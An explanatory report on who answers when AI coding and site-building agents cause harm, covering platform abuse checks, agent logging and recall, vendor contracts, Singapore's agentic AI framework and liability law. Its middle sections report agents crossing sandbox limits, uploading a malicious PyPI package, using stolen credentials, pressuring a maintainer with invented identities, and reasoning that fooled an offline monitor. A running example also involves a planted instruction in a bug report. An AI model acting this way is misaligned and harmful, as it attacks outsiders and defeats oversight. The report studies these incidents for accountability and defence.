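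A paid account can help a scammer if nobody checks who is paying. When Proofpoint published its report, sites from free accounts carried an "Edit with Lovable" badge. Paying customers could remove the badge and use their own domain, and both changes make a fake page more convincing.

A platform would do better to limit what new accounts can publish than how many requests they can make. In 2025, Lovable's free plan allowed five requests a day, but Proofpoint noted that a single request could produce a complete website. One site was enough for a large campaign. A platform could, for example, hold any page that asks for a password until someone has reviewed it. Lovable told Proofpoint in 2025 that it planned to proactively detect and block fraudulent accounts by that autumn.

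These checks are hardest on people with little money or few documents. A student may have no payment card, and a teacher whose class opens thirty accounts in one afternoon may look like a fraudster. A platform can reduce this burden by letting anyone build in private and asking for proof only when they publish.

### Detecting impersonation

A platform can compare the logos, layouts and addresses of new sites with those of well-known brands. Lovable's rules provide a simple standard for this check because they prohibit exact copies of known sites that use the real names and logos. Lovable treats these copies as malicious regardless of why they were made.

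Lovable's detection should work best for sites that imitate famous companies. Yet the sites that Red Access found in May 2026 imitated some of the best-known brands in America, so the detection either missed them or acted too slowly. Imitations of less famous organizations are harder to detect. In one campaign from June 2025, the emails posed as the recipients' own human resources departments, and no list of brands covers every employer. Pages that show only a captcha are also harder to detect because they may not imitate anyone.

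The strict standard also flags legitimate work. A student may copy a famous homepage as an exercise, and a design agency may rebuild a client's site with the client's real logo. Lovable already requires proof of brand ownership from people who report impersonation, and it could accept the same proof from an agency before publication.

### Takedown

As a last resort, the platform can remove the site. In *Phishing/Fraud Report*, an undated help page, Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and gives priority to active phishing. Under its terms, Lovable normally gives seven days' notice before taking back a web address, but it can act immediately in cases of abuse. Replit also relies on user reports, which its staff review, and may ban people for serious violations.

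Takedown can remove any kind of harmful site, including those that no scanner recognises, but somebody has to find the site first. A takedown that takes a day may also be too late to stop much of a phishing campaign, because many recipients open an email within hours of receiving it. Removing a leaking app, like withdrawing a package, can't recover the copies that strangers have already made.

Reports often fail for practical reasons. The dispute between Red Access and the platforms was partly about missing addresses. Lovable says in its rules that it will not review reports that are incomplete or sent to the wrong inbox. The rules list a web form for reports, but the help page lists an email address. Someone who finds their bank's logo on a fake page shouldn't have to work out which is current.

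Removal can also harm innocent people. A competitor might file a false report, and a shop whose site is down for a day loses that day's orders. Lovable lets its customers appeal. If an app is leaking data, the platform could close the database and leave the page online, which would protect users' data without taking the whole business offline.

### Mass posting and mailing

An agent can build apps that send messages as well as apps that display pages. Suppose a florist asks for a tool that emails every past customer before Valentine's Day. The same code could send a million people an advertisement for a fake investment. The two uses differ in whether the recipients agreed to hear from the sender and whether the message is true, neither of which is visible in the code.

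Replit's rules prohibit spam, and they ban spam bots and cryptocurrency miners as programs that use too many resources. Lovable's Platform Rules focus on content and ban fake news, fake giveaways and false coupon campaigns, but they have no section on bulk messages. Lovable's terms also prohibit using the service to "disseminate harmful, misleading, unlawful, or infringing content", and presenting AI output as human work where that could deceive or harm people. Posting truthful but unwanted content in bulk would break Replit's rules more clearly than Lovable's.

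Content rules are hard to apply to an app that writes new messages after publication, because the platform's scan may find only instructions for writing them. A limit on the number of messages is easier to enforce, but it would also stop a school from telling every parent about a closure. A platform could start each new app with a low limit and raise it once the user shows that the recipients have signed up.

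Companies separate from the build-and-publish platforms still send much of the email. The criminals in Proofpoint's report built pages on Lovable but sent their emails through services such as SendGrid and Zoho Forms. Those services can detect a sudden surge in email or many complaints and cut off the sender, even if the app's host has noticed nothing. If build-and-publish platforms began to offer bulk mailing themselves, that check would disappear unless they also took on the monitoring.

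## Monitoring, logging and recall after release

Some bad releases get past every check. The company then has to notice the fault, find out how it happened and withdraw what it can, often while customers are already complaining. It can do this quickly only if it kept the right records beforehand.

### What an agent's log should contain

Suppose the planted diagnostic file reaches npm in version 2.4.1, and a week later a user finds the company's passwords in it. OpenAI notes in its account of running Codex that ordinary security logs mostly show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a connection. From such logs on the programmer's machine, the company would learn that something copied a file into the package and that the machine contacted npm, but not what the programmer had asked for, who approved the upload, or what the agent had read before it added the file.

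Codex can export its own log in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. The log covers user prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, the use of MCP servers, and the connections that the network filter allowed or refused. For version 2.4.1, the records might look like this:

| Record | Entry | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Fix the bug, publish 2.4.1 and redeploy | Nobody asked for a diagnostic file |
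| Tool calls | Commands that read the bug report, copied the file and uploaded the package | When the file entered the package |
| Approval decisions | The programmer approved the upload at 16:40 | A person allowed it, perhaps after seeing only the command |
| Results | The text of the bug report, and npm's confirmation | The instruction to add the file came from the bug report |
| Network decisions | The filter allowed npm and refused an unknown address | The agent also tried to contact somewhere else |

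If the results were missing, the company would know that the agent had added the file but not why. It might then blame the model and leave the hostile bug report in place for the next agent to read.

At OpenAI, security software on staff computers raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. A second AI agent then reads the Codex log and judges whether the action was expected, an honest mistake or something more serious, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI doesn't report how often these judgements are right.

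A company should also keep a copy of each package it publishes, and log which model ran, which credential it used and which permission rules applied at the time. The log should go straight to a separate system, because an agent that can edit files on the programmer's machine may be able to edit a log stored there. With OpenAI's format, companies can collect the logs centrally.

### The Mythos 5 package on PyPI

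Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that published malicious software nobody had asked it to release. The model, Claude Mythos 5, was taking part in a security exercise, built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in tests of what a model can do.

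According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. Mythos 5 decided to reach its target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, and spent most of the run trying to get an account to upload it from. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and continued.

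Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's automated defences removed the package in less than an hour. (Anthropic first reported about 90 minutes in its September assessment and corrected the figure the next day.) The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

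PyPI therefore dealt with the package long before Anthropic knew that its test had produced it. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all security evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic never gave a date for the PyPI run, so it is unclear how long the incident went unnoticed.

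According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had the transcripts from the start, but it generally reviewed only a sample of those from evaluations, and only after the evaluations had run. The July search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as serious.

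### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misinformed about their surroundings and had, arguably reasonably, taken real systems for simulated ones. By 31 August, it described both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models' behaviour. On 9 September, it said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

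The new interpretation is based largely on experiments with the saved transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said the system was real in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted against outside systems about as often as before. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it.

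Some results favor the model. In reruns where one line of output showed unambiguously that a machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and tools for examining the model's internal state showed only weak signs of hidden doubt. The September interpretation is still more convincing than the July one because it is based on tests of what the model does when the evidence changes, rather than on the model's own account.

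Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the model's training. It now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff had found the version trained without those tasks much more usable. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

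Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But in Anthropic's own simulations of software and operations work, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict how often this would happen in real work, because the testers designed the tasks so that an agent couldn't finish them without crossing the boundary. The results do show that the tendency isn't limited to security exercises.

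#### METR's investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR gets wide access to transcripts and may question staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. It has published two other documents about Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about the speed of research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. That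 reason should apply less to evidence about the incidents, but outsiders may still have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

### Which safeguards would have caught it

Anthropic later ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The incidents were the PyPI case, an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 on a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and a break-in by an internal research model.

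| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed (flagged about 1% of actions) | Caught (flagged about 50% during the attack) | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |

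The live monitor blocks an escape attempt before the harness runs the command, then ends the task and alerts a person. Its perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic built the monitor in response to these incidents. A fairer test would use escapes its designers hadn't seen.

The filters in Fable 5, a model on general release, would have stopped each run almost immediately because the instructions described an attack. When the filters received only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. This is strong evidence that they would stop someone from using Claude for a similar attack. But they are designed to detect cyberattacks, not accidents such as an agent including a password file in a software release.

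Auto mode's results depended on how suspicious the run looked. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action after a denial, and the reviewer usually blocked that too, so Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the attack or brought in the user. The research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the reviewer had instructions not to block intended exercise activity, so auto mode might not have prevented the harm.

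### The trouble with reading an agent's reasoning

The offline monitor missed the PyPI case because it relied on Mythos 5's own explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor classified Mythos 5's actions as permitted by the exercise. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

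Removing the reasoning everywhere would cause the monitor to miss other harms. It caught the research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and the commands and results alone didn't raise an alarm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms, which is easier to justify for releases than for every file edit.

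The written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because models don't always write down everything that affects their actions. Using the reasoning as a training signal can make this worse, because a model could learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that it had accidentally done it in a fraction of its runs. It has since added technical measures to make this less likely.

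Outsiders may see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and even that may be missing. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. During tests in Britain, the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it wouldn't assist with plans involving deception and account compromise, according to The Record. An investigator reading that log would find a refusal where a summary was most needed. Records of commands, results and approvals are a better basis for reconstructing an incident, and investigators can check leads from the reasoning against them.

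### Why a recall is only partial

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package quickly, but by then the model had the security company's credentials. After a package is removed, the affected company still has to revoke any stolen credentials, and it can't do that until it learns of the theft. When Anthropic published its July report, neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

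Removal can also take longer. A malicious release of telnyx, an established package, could be installed from PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes (PyPI, 2026). The first report arrived 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour and 57 minutes later. The quarantine was automatic, because PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters. Even so, PyPI warns that systems which always fetch the newest version leave researchers very little time to react.

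Some people install packages from mirrors, which are third-party copies of the registry. PyPI now gives each project a status, such as "active" or "quarantined", but this helps only if mirrors and installation tools check it. The owners of servers that already run a quarantined package need a separate warning.

Nobody can recall a message once someone has read it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a security challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. It reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure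 the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The malicious code would have been fairly easy to remove if the maintainer had spotted it after accepting it. But deleting the agent's accounts wouldn't recover the time the maintainer spent on them or make the next unknown contributor easier to trust.

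### What to do when a release goes wrong

If version 2.4.1 has gone out with passwords in it, the company should work through these steps:

1. Stop the agent, including its subagents and any scheduled runs. Save the logs and a copy of the sandbox, since a system that destroys sandboxes after each task would also destroy evidence.
2. Revoke every credential that the agent used, could read or put in the package, along with any it created. After a phishing attack in 2025, PyPI (2025) had to revoke two tokens that the attackers had generated for themselves.
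3. Withdraw what it can. Since the company can't remove 2.4.1 itself, it should move the "latest" tag back to the previous release, attach a warning to 2.4.1, report the leak to npm and publish a clean 2.4.2. It should also restore the old version of the web service if the fault affects it.
4. Notify npm, the projects that depend on the package, and anyone whose data or passwords got out. The notice should name the version, say when it was available and tell people what to replace. The law may set its own deadlines for reporting.
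5. Reconstruct what happened from the logs, then look for the same cause elsewhere, such as other agents that have read the same bug report.

The company should revoke the credentials before it deals with the package, because a thief who already has them no longer needs the package. Users need to know which version is unsafe, so the company can send the notices before it understands the cause and explain the planted instruction later.

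The real cases took a similar course. The UK institute declared an incident, ended its tests and quarantined the test environments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding real-time monitoring. Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the first day of its review, but didn't tell the affected organisations until three days after it had identified the incidents. When it published its report, it still hadn't reached one of the three organisations. Three days is short for an investigation, but a stolen credential that still works could be misused in that time.

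A small company should decide in advance who can carry out each step. If only one maintainer can approve a release on npm, the company can't publish the clean version until that person is available.

### What logging costs in privacy

A log detailed enough to explain the release of 2.4.1 also contains the customer's bug report, possibly with personal details, and any password that appeared in a command's output. Anyone who breaks into the logging system gets all of it. The log also contains everything the programmer asked the agent, including questions they might have been embarrassed to ask a colleague.

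OpenAI records its staff's prompts through a setting that companies can turn on. Without the prompts, a company loses the best evidence of whether an agent followed its instructions or went beyond them. OpenAI also uses the logs to track how widely staff have adopted Codex and which tools they use with it. This is useful for planning, but employees may reasonably object if records kept for security are used to measure their work. Some might switch to personal accounts, where the company would have no log.

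A company can reduce these drawbacks by removing known secrets before it stores a log, and by requiring a stated reason before anyone reads a colleague's prompts. It can also share only some of its logs after an incident. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

Deleting logs early is the simplest way to protect privacy, but it is also the way that most hinders investigation. A company might keep full transcripts of everyday edits for a few weeks and those of releases for a year or more. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and was discovered in August, so a rule that deleted all transcripts after 90 days would have removed the record of it before anyone knew it had happened.

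## Dividing responsibility through contracts, policies and official guidance

If an AI agent publishes a release that contains the company's passwords, someone has to warn the people affected, pay for the repairs and change whatever allowed the mistake. Contracts and usage policies assign some of these responsibilities in advance, and governments have begun to advise companies on the rest.

A common starting point is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented a harm and knew, or should have known, about it. This is easy to apply when a single party meets both conditions. In the leak of 2.4.1, five parties each had some control. The model developer could have trained the model to ignore the planted instruction, and the product maker could have shown the programmer a list of the package's files. npm could have searched the upload for passwords, the company could have required staging,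 and the programmer could have inspected the package before approving it. Any one of them might have stopped the leak alone, so each can fairly blame the other four.

Tying duty to knowledge also rewards ignorance, because a host that never scans its customers' apps doesn't learn which ones are dangerous and so has no duty to act on them. The principle therefore needs the words "should have known", and the parties then argue about what those words cover.

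### Who answers for an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 8 October 2025, apply to individuals, such as a freelancer with a personal subscription. They make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning steps that Anthropic's services take on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Anthropic warns that Actions may not work as the user intended and tells users not to rely on them without checking independently. That advice is easier to follow for an answer on a screen than for an upload to npm, which takes effect before anyone can check it. It also fits poorly with auto mode, which is meant to let people check less.

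Businesses sign separate contracts. The 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". An output is what the model produces, so it was less clear who was responsible for a command that an agent had already run. OpenAI has since addressed this in its *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026. A section on "dots", its autonomous agents, and "related agentic features" makes users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and requires them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI doesn't say there whether Codex is a related feature, and its separate clause on Codex warns only that other people's licences may apply to generated code.

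Anthropic has tightened its wording too. In May 2026, its policy required only that agentic uses comply with the general rules, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for making sure the agents they build or deploy follow the rules, including when the agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

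Under this wording, an overeager agent can put its user in breach. Anthropic forbids bypassing other services' guardrails. If the agent in the running example switched off npm's requirement for a second approver, the company would break that rule, perhaps without knowing until somebody read the log.

The same policy bans creating or distributing malware, breaking into systems, spam, and phishing, including websites that mimic legitimate ones. It allows security research that the system's owner has authorised. In 2025, Anthropic added a detailed section on attacks against computers and networks. *Usage Policy Update* (2025) linked the change to the growing abilities of agents such as Claude Code. Anthropic can warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end their access.

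Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review AI advice before someone relies on it in fields such as law, medicine and hiring. The requirement doesn't cover software releases, so the policy lets an agent publish a package to millions of programmers without human review, although Anthropic recommends elsewhere that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

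Contracts also determine who pays. A cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's costs if an outsider brings a claim. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, an undated supplement for business customers, sets a separate cap for trial products.

| Contract | Limit on what the vendor pays | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | The user covers claims against Anthropic |
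| Anthropic, beta services for businesses | Twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | Anthropic owes none |
| OpenAI, businesses (2025 text) | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | OpenAI covers some intellectual property claims. The customer covers claims about its content, its applications and its breaches |

A freelancer who pays Anthropic $20 a month could recover at most $120 under the contract, even if an agent had destroyed a client's database. A company that pays OpenAI $500 a month could normally recover up to $6,000, which is twelve months of fees, and OpenAI excludes lost profits in most cases. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI has replaced the 2025 agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026. The machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same twelve-month limit.

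OpenAI promises businesses that its services will broadly match their documentation. But it also tells customers that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, so a customer could hardly claim that OpenAI broke its promise because Auto-review missed one action.

The vendors' indemnities cover copied work but offer little protection if the software causes damage. If version 2.4.1 contained somebody else's code, OpenAI might have to defend the company. OpenAI makes no such promise if 2.4.1 leaks passwords or the web service charges cards twice. The promise on copied work has six exceptions in the November 2026 terms. It lapses if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, which could matter to a programmer who works with the protections off. It also lapses if the customer modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't supply. On a strict reading, this could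 exclude most bug fixes, because a fix becomes part of an existing program. Anthropic gives its business customers a similar promise with similar exceptions, according to ConductAtlas.

Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A model developer can't tell whether a $20 subscription is attached to a hobby project or a hospital's records, and if it had to insure both, the hobbyist would pay for the hospital's risk. Caps are common in software contracts for this reason. But the same low cap also applies to failures that only the vendor can prevent, such as a fault in its own automated reviewer, and the case for it is weaker there.

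None of these contracts binds a stranger who installs version 2.4.1 and loses data. That person may have no agreement with the company or the model developer, in which case general law decides whether they can claim compensation.

### Singapore's framework

On 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development ministry, MDDI, announced the first government guide on agentic AI. The guide comes from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

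IMDA starts from the rule that organisations which deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It then asks each organisation to divide the work among four groups:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them.
- Security teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses.
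- Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

In the running example, two or three people would do all of this, and the programmer who started the agent might also check it. IMDA accepts that organisations differ and offers the division as an illustration.

IMDA advises deployers of third-party products to check the contract's terms on security, performance and data protection. They should also ask vendors for features such as narrowly scoped API keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If any of this is missing, they should consider another product or give the agent less access.

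IMDA has much less advice for model developers. It includes them in its chain of responsible parties but mostly relies on deployers, as their customers, to put pressure on them. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a three-person company has to accept OpenAI's standard contract or choose another provider. Restricting the agent's access is the one part of this advice that a small company can follow without anyone else's agreement.

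An organisation should tell its users what an agent can do, which data it can reach and what they must do themselves. IMDA warns that people who "vibe code", building software by describing it to an agent, may be unable to judge whether the code is sound. This is a problem for any contract that holds users responsible because they approved the result. IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject an agent's requests and how quickly they answer, since very few rejections may mean they approve without reading. By that measure, the very high approval rate among Claude Code users would at least justify an audit.

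One of IMDA's case studies, on Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, shows how a product maker and a deployer can share the work of safeguarding an agent. Tencent decides which actions need approval by default and has the agent explain complex commands in plain language. Customers can loosen the settings for a documentation site or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. If the approvals fail, it is fairly easy to see whether Tencent's default or the customer's change caused the problem.

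France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has published a note on agents, following comments from its counterparts in Britain and Spain, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. European data protection law already places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Somebody who publishes an app with a sign-up form can become a controller without realising it.

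### When one company builds the agent and hosts the result

OpenAI now lets people create and publish websites from ChatGPT. For these sites it fills three of the five roles, as model developer, agent product maker and platform. If responsibility were assigned according to control, OpenAI would carry more of it than a company with only one role.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms*, updated on 6 November 2026, make the user the controller of data that visitors provide. In its help page *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, OpenAI tells users to check a preview before publishing and makes them responsible for the site and its content. They must also ensure that anything visitors post is lawful. OpenAI bans protected health information from the sites and requires an outside payment provider to handle card details. In a workplace, administrators can help determine who may publish,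 according to OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace*.

A preview shows the florist from the earlier example whether the order form looks right, but not whether strangers can read the orders. That second question was the subject of a dispute between a researcher and Lovable.

#### CVE-2025-48757

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer discovered that apps built with Lovable often had weak row-level security in their databases. Palmer reported the problem to Lovable the next day, according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, an account by the software vendor Superblocks. More than 170 apps were exposed. Tests on them retrieved phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

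The flaw received the number CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 30 May. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. America's cybersecurity agency judged that attackers could automate exploiting it, according to GCVE (2025). *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the American government's vulnerability database (NVD), marks the entry as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. The objection was still there when INCIBE last changed its entry in April 2026, and the catalogue has no means of deciding such disputes.

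Lovable's best argument is that only the florist can say which data should be public. Palmer's description partly supports this, since it refers to rules that don't match what the app is meant to do.

Palmer (2025) argues in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's default design shifts the burden of security to whoever builds the app, because the apps run mostly in the visitor's browser and depend on outside services for storage and login. But the customer only describes the app, and Lovable's agent writes the code, so customers accept responsibility for security rules that they didn't write and often can't read.

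Palmer's argument is stronger when an app has no access rules at all, because Lovable can detect that without knowing anything about the florist's business. Lovable's argument is stronger when a rule exists but allows too much access. In practice, both companies have moved towards Palmer's view, Lovable by scanning apps at publication and Supabase by closing new tables by default, though neither has conceded the point.

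### Three views of who should be responsible

The PocketOS case raised the same disagreement. A coding agent found a Railway token with overly broad permissions in a file and used it to delete a live database.

#### Whoever runs the agent

One reason to hold the organisation that runs an agent responsible is that it chooses the task, what the agent can access and whether to use an agent at all. It also gains from the work and is usually the only party that knows which data matter. Holding it responsible gives outsiders who are harmed one party to approach instead of several. If vendors paid for every loss, careless customers would have less reason to keep backups.

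On this view, PocketOS bears the loss, because it created the token, left it where the agent could read it and had no recent backup available. The main objection is that, by Crane's account, PocketOS didn't know what the token could do.

#### Whoever designed the defaults

Many people keep the default settings. A designer chooses them once for thousands of customers, sees which mistakes those customers repeat, and can test a safer version. If customers bear every loss, the designer has little financial reason to add a safeguard that makes the product slower to set up.

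Under this view, Railway bears most of the blame because its page for creating tokens was unclear and its API deleted the volume immediately. Cursor's maker might also bear some if its default settings let the agent open an unrelated file.

Holding designers responsible for harm works badly when a user has overridden a good default. If a programmer turns off the sandbox and the agent then deletes a database, the sandbox's designer did nothing wrong. Designers who had to pay for the damage anyway would probably lock settings that experts need.

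#### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Assigning the loss to that party is meant to encourage the least expensive precaution that works. If 10,000 customers each spent an hour checking what their tokens could do, the checks would take 10,000 hours and some customers would still get it wrong. By contrast, Railway added its 48-hour delay for API deletions within days.

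The test can also divide responsibility for a single accident. Railway was the party that could most cheaply have fixed the token page and the instant deletion, while PocketOS could most cheaply have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. That copy would also have protected PocketOS from faults at Railway unrelated to agents.

Somebody has to estimate these costs after the accident, when the missing precaution looks obvious, so the rule gives a small company little certainty. The answer also changes as products improve. Now that Railway delays deletions, a customer who doesn't notice a deletion for two days has a weaker complaint than PocketOS had.

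This third view is the most convincing guide to who should change what, but it works poorly for strangers, who shouldn't have to compare five companies' prevention costs before they can ask for compensation. It makes more sense to hold the organisation that ran the agent responsible to them first, then let it recover money from whoever could have prevented the harm more cheaply. The vendors' contracts largely block this recovery. A company that owes its customers $200,000 because of a vendor's bad default may be able to recover only a year's fees.

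### Responsibility for version 2.4.1

The table applies this combined approach to the running example. If the release harms an outsider, the company is the first party responsible to them. The last column lists who should ultimately bear the cost, which often differs from what the contracts provide.

| Safeguard | Who sets it | Who checks it | Who should answer if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to planted instructions | Model developer | The developer and outside testers | Model developer, if the attack was a familiar kind |
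| Rules on which actions need approval | Product maker supplies defaults, company adjusts them | Company, by trying sample commands | Product maker for a bad default, company for a rule it loosened |
| Sandbox and network limits | Product maker builds them, company configures them | Company | Product maker for a flaw, company if it switched them off |
| Publishing credential | npm offers the options, company chooses | Company, by reviewing its tokens | Company, unless npm's description was misleading |
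| Approval of the upload | Company requires it, programmer gives it | A colleague who samples past approvals | Company, or the product maker if the prompt hid the package's contents |
| Review before merging | Company | Second reviewer | Company |
| Staging | npm runs it, company turns it on | Maintainer who compares the files with the last release | Company if nobody looked, npm if it released the package without approval |
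| Malware scan | npm | npm | npm for known malware, company for its own leaked passwords |
| Gradual rollout of the web service | Company sets the limits, host carries them out | Company, by watching errors and payments | Company, or the host if it ignored the limits |
| Logs | Product maker provides them, company stores them | Company, by reconstructing a past release | Company if it kept none, product maker if they omit actions |
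| Recall and warnings | Company prepares them, npm limits what it can withdraw | Company, by rehearsing | Company |

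## Legal liability when an agent's release causes harm

General law, rather than the vendors' contracts, decides whether a third party who loses data because of an agent's release can claim compensation. In California, the claim would probably depend on whether somebody was careless. In the European Union, new rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026 and make its manufacturer pay for some losses even if nobody was careless.

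### Four ways to claim

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the harm. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, according to the Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025). If an agent released a package version that deleted someone's files, a court would ask what a reasonable software company does before a release. Proof that a maintainer tested the package would help the company, while a log showing that the maintainer approved it after four seconds would help the claimant.

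Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer has to pay if the claimant shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American courts developed this rule for physical goods and haven't settled whether it covers software. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app go ahead. The ruling came early in the case, and courts in California don't have to follow it.

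A contract claim depends on what the parties agreed. Most open-source packages have a licence that disclaims all warranties, so a programmer who installs version 2.4.1 would usually get nothing from the company this way. A paying customer of the web service has a better chance if the terms promise anything about data.

The law also makes some people liable for harm that others cause. An employer normally pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, so a claimant would sue the company rather than its programmer. This rule doesn't clearly cover AI agents, because in law an agent is a person or organisation with authority to act for somebody else, and a coding agent is neither. Courts can sometimes apply the idea to the business that sells the software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday itself, which sells hiring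 software, was the employers' agent because they had delegated screening to its product.

### Why the agent can't be the defendant

A defendant must be a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court. An AI agent can do none of these, and it would have no money to pay damages even if a court ordered it to.

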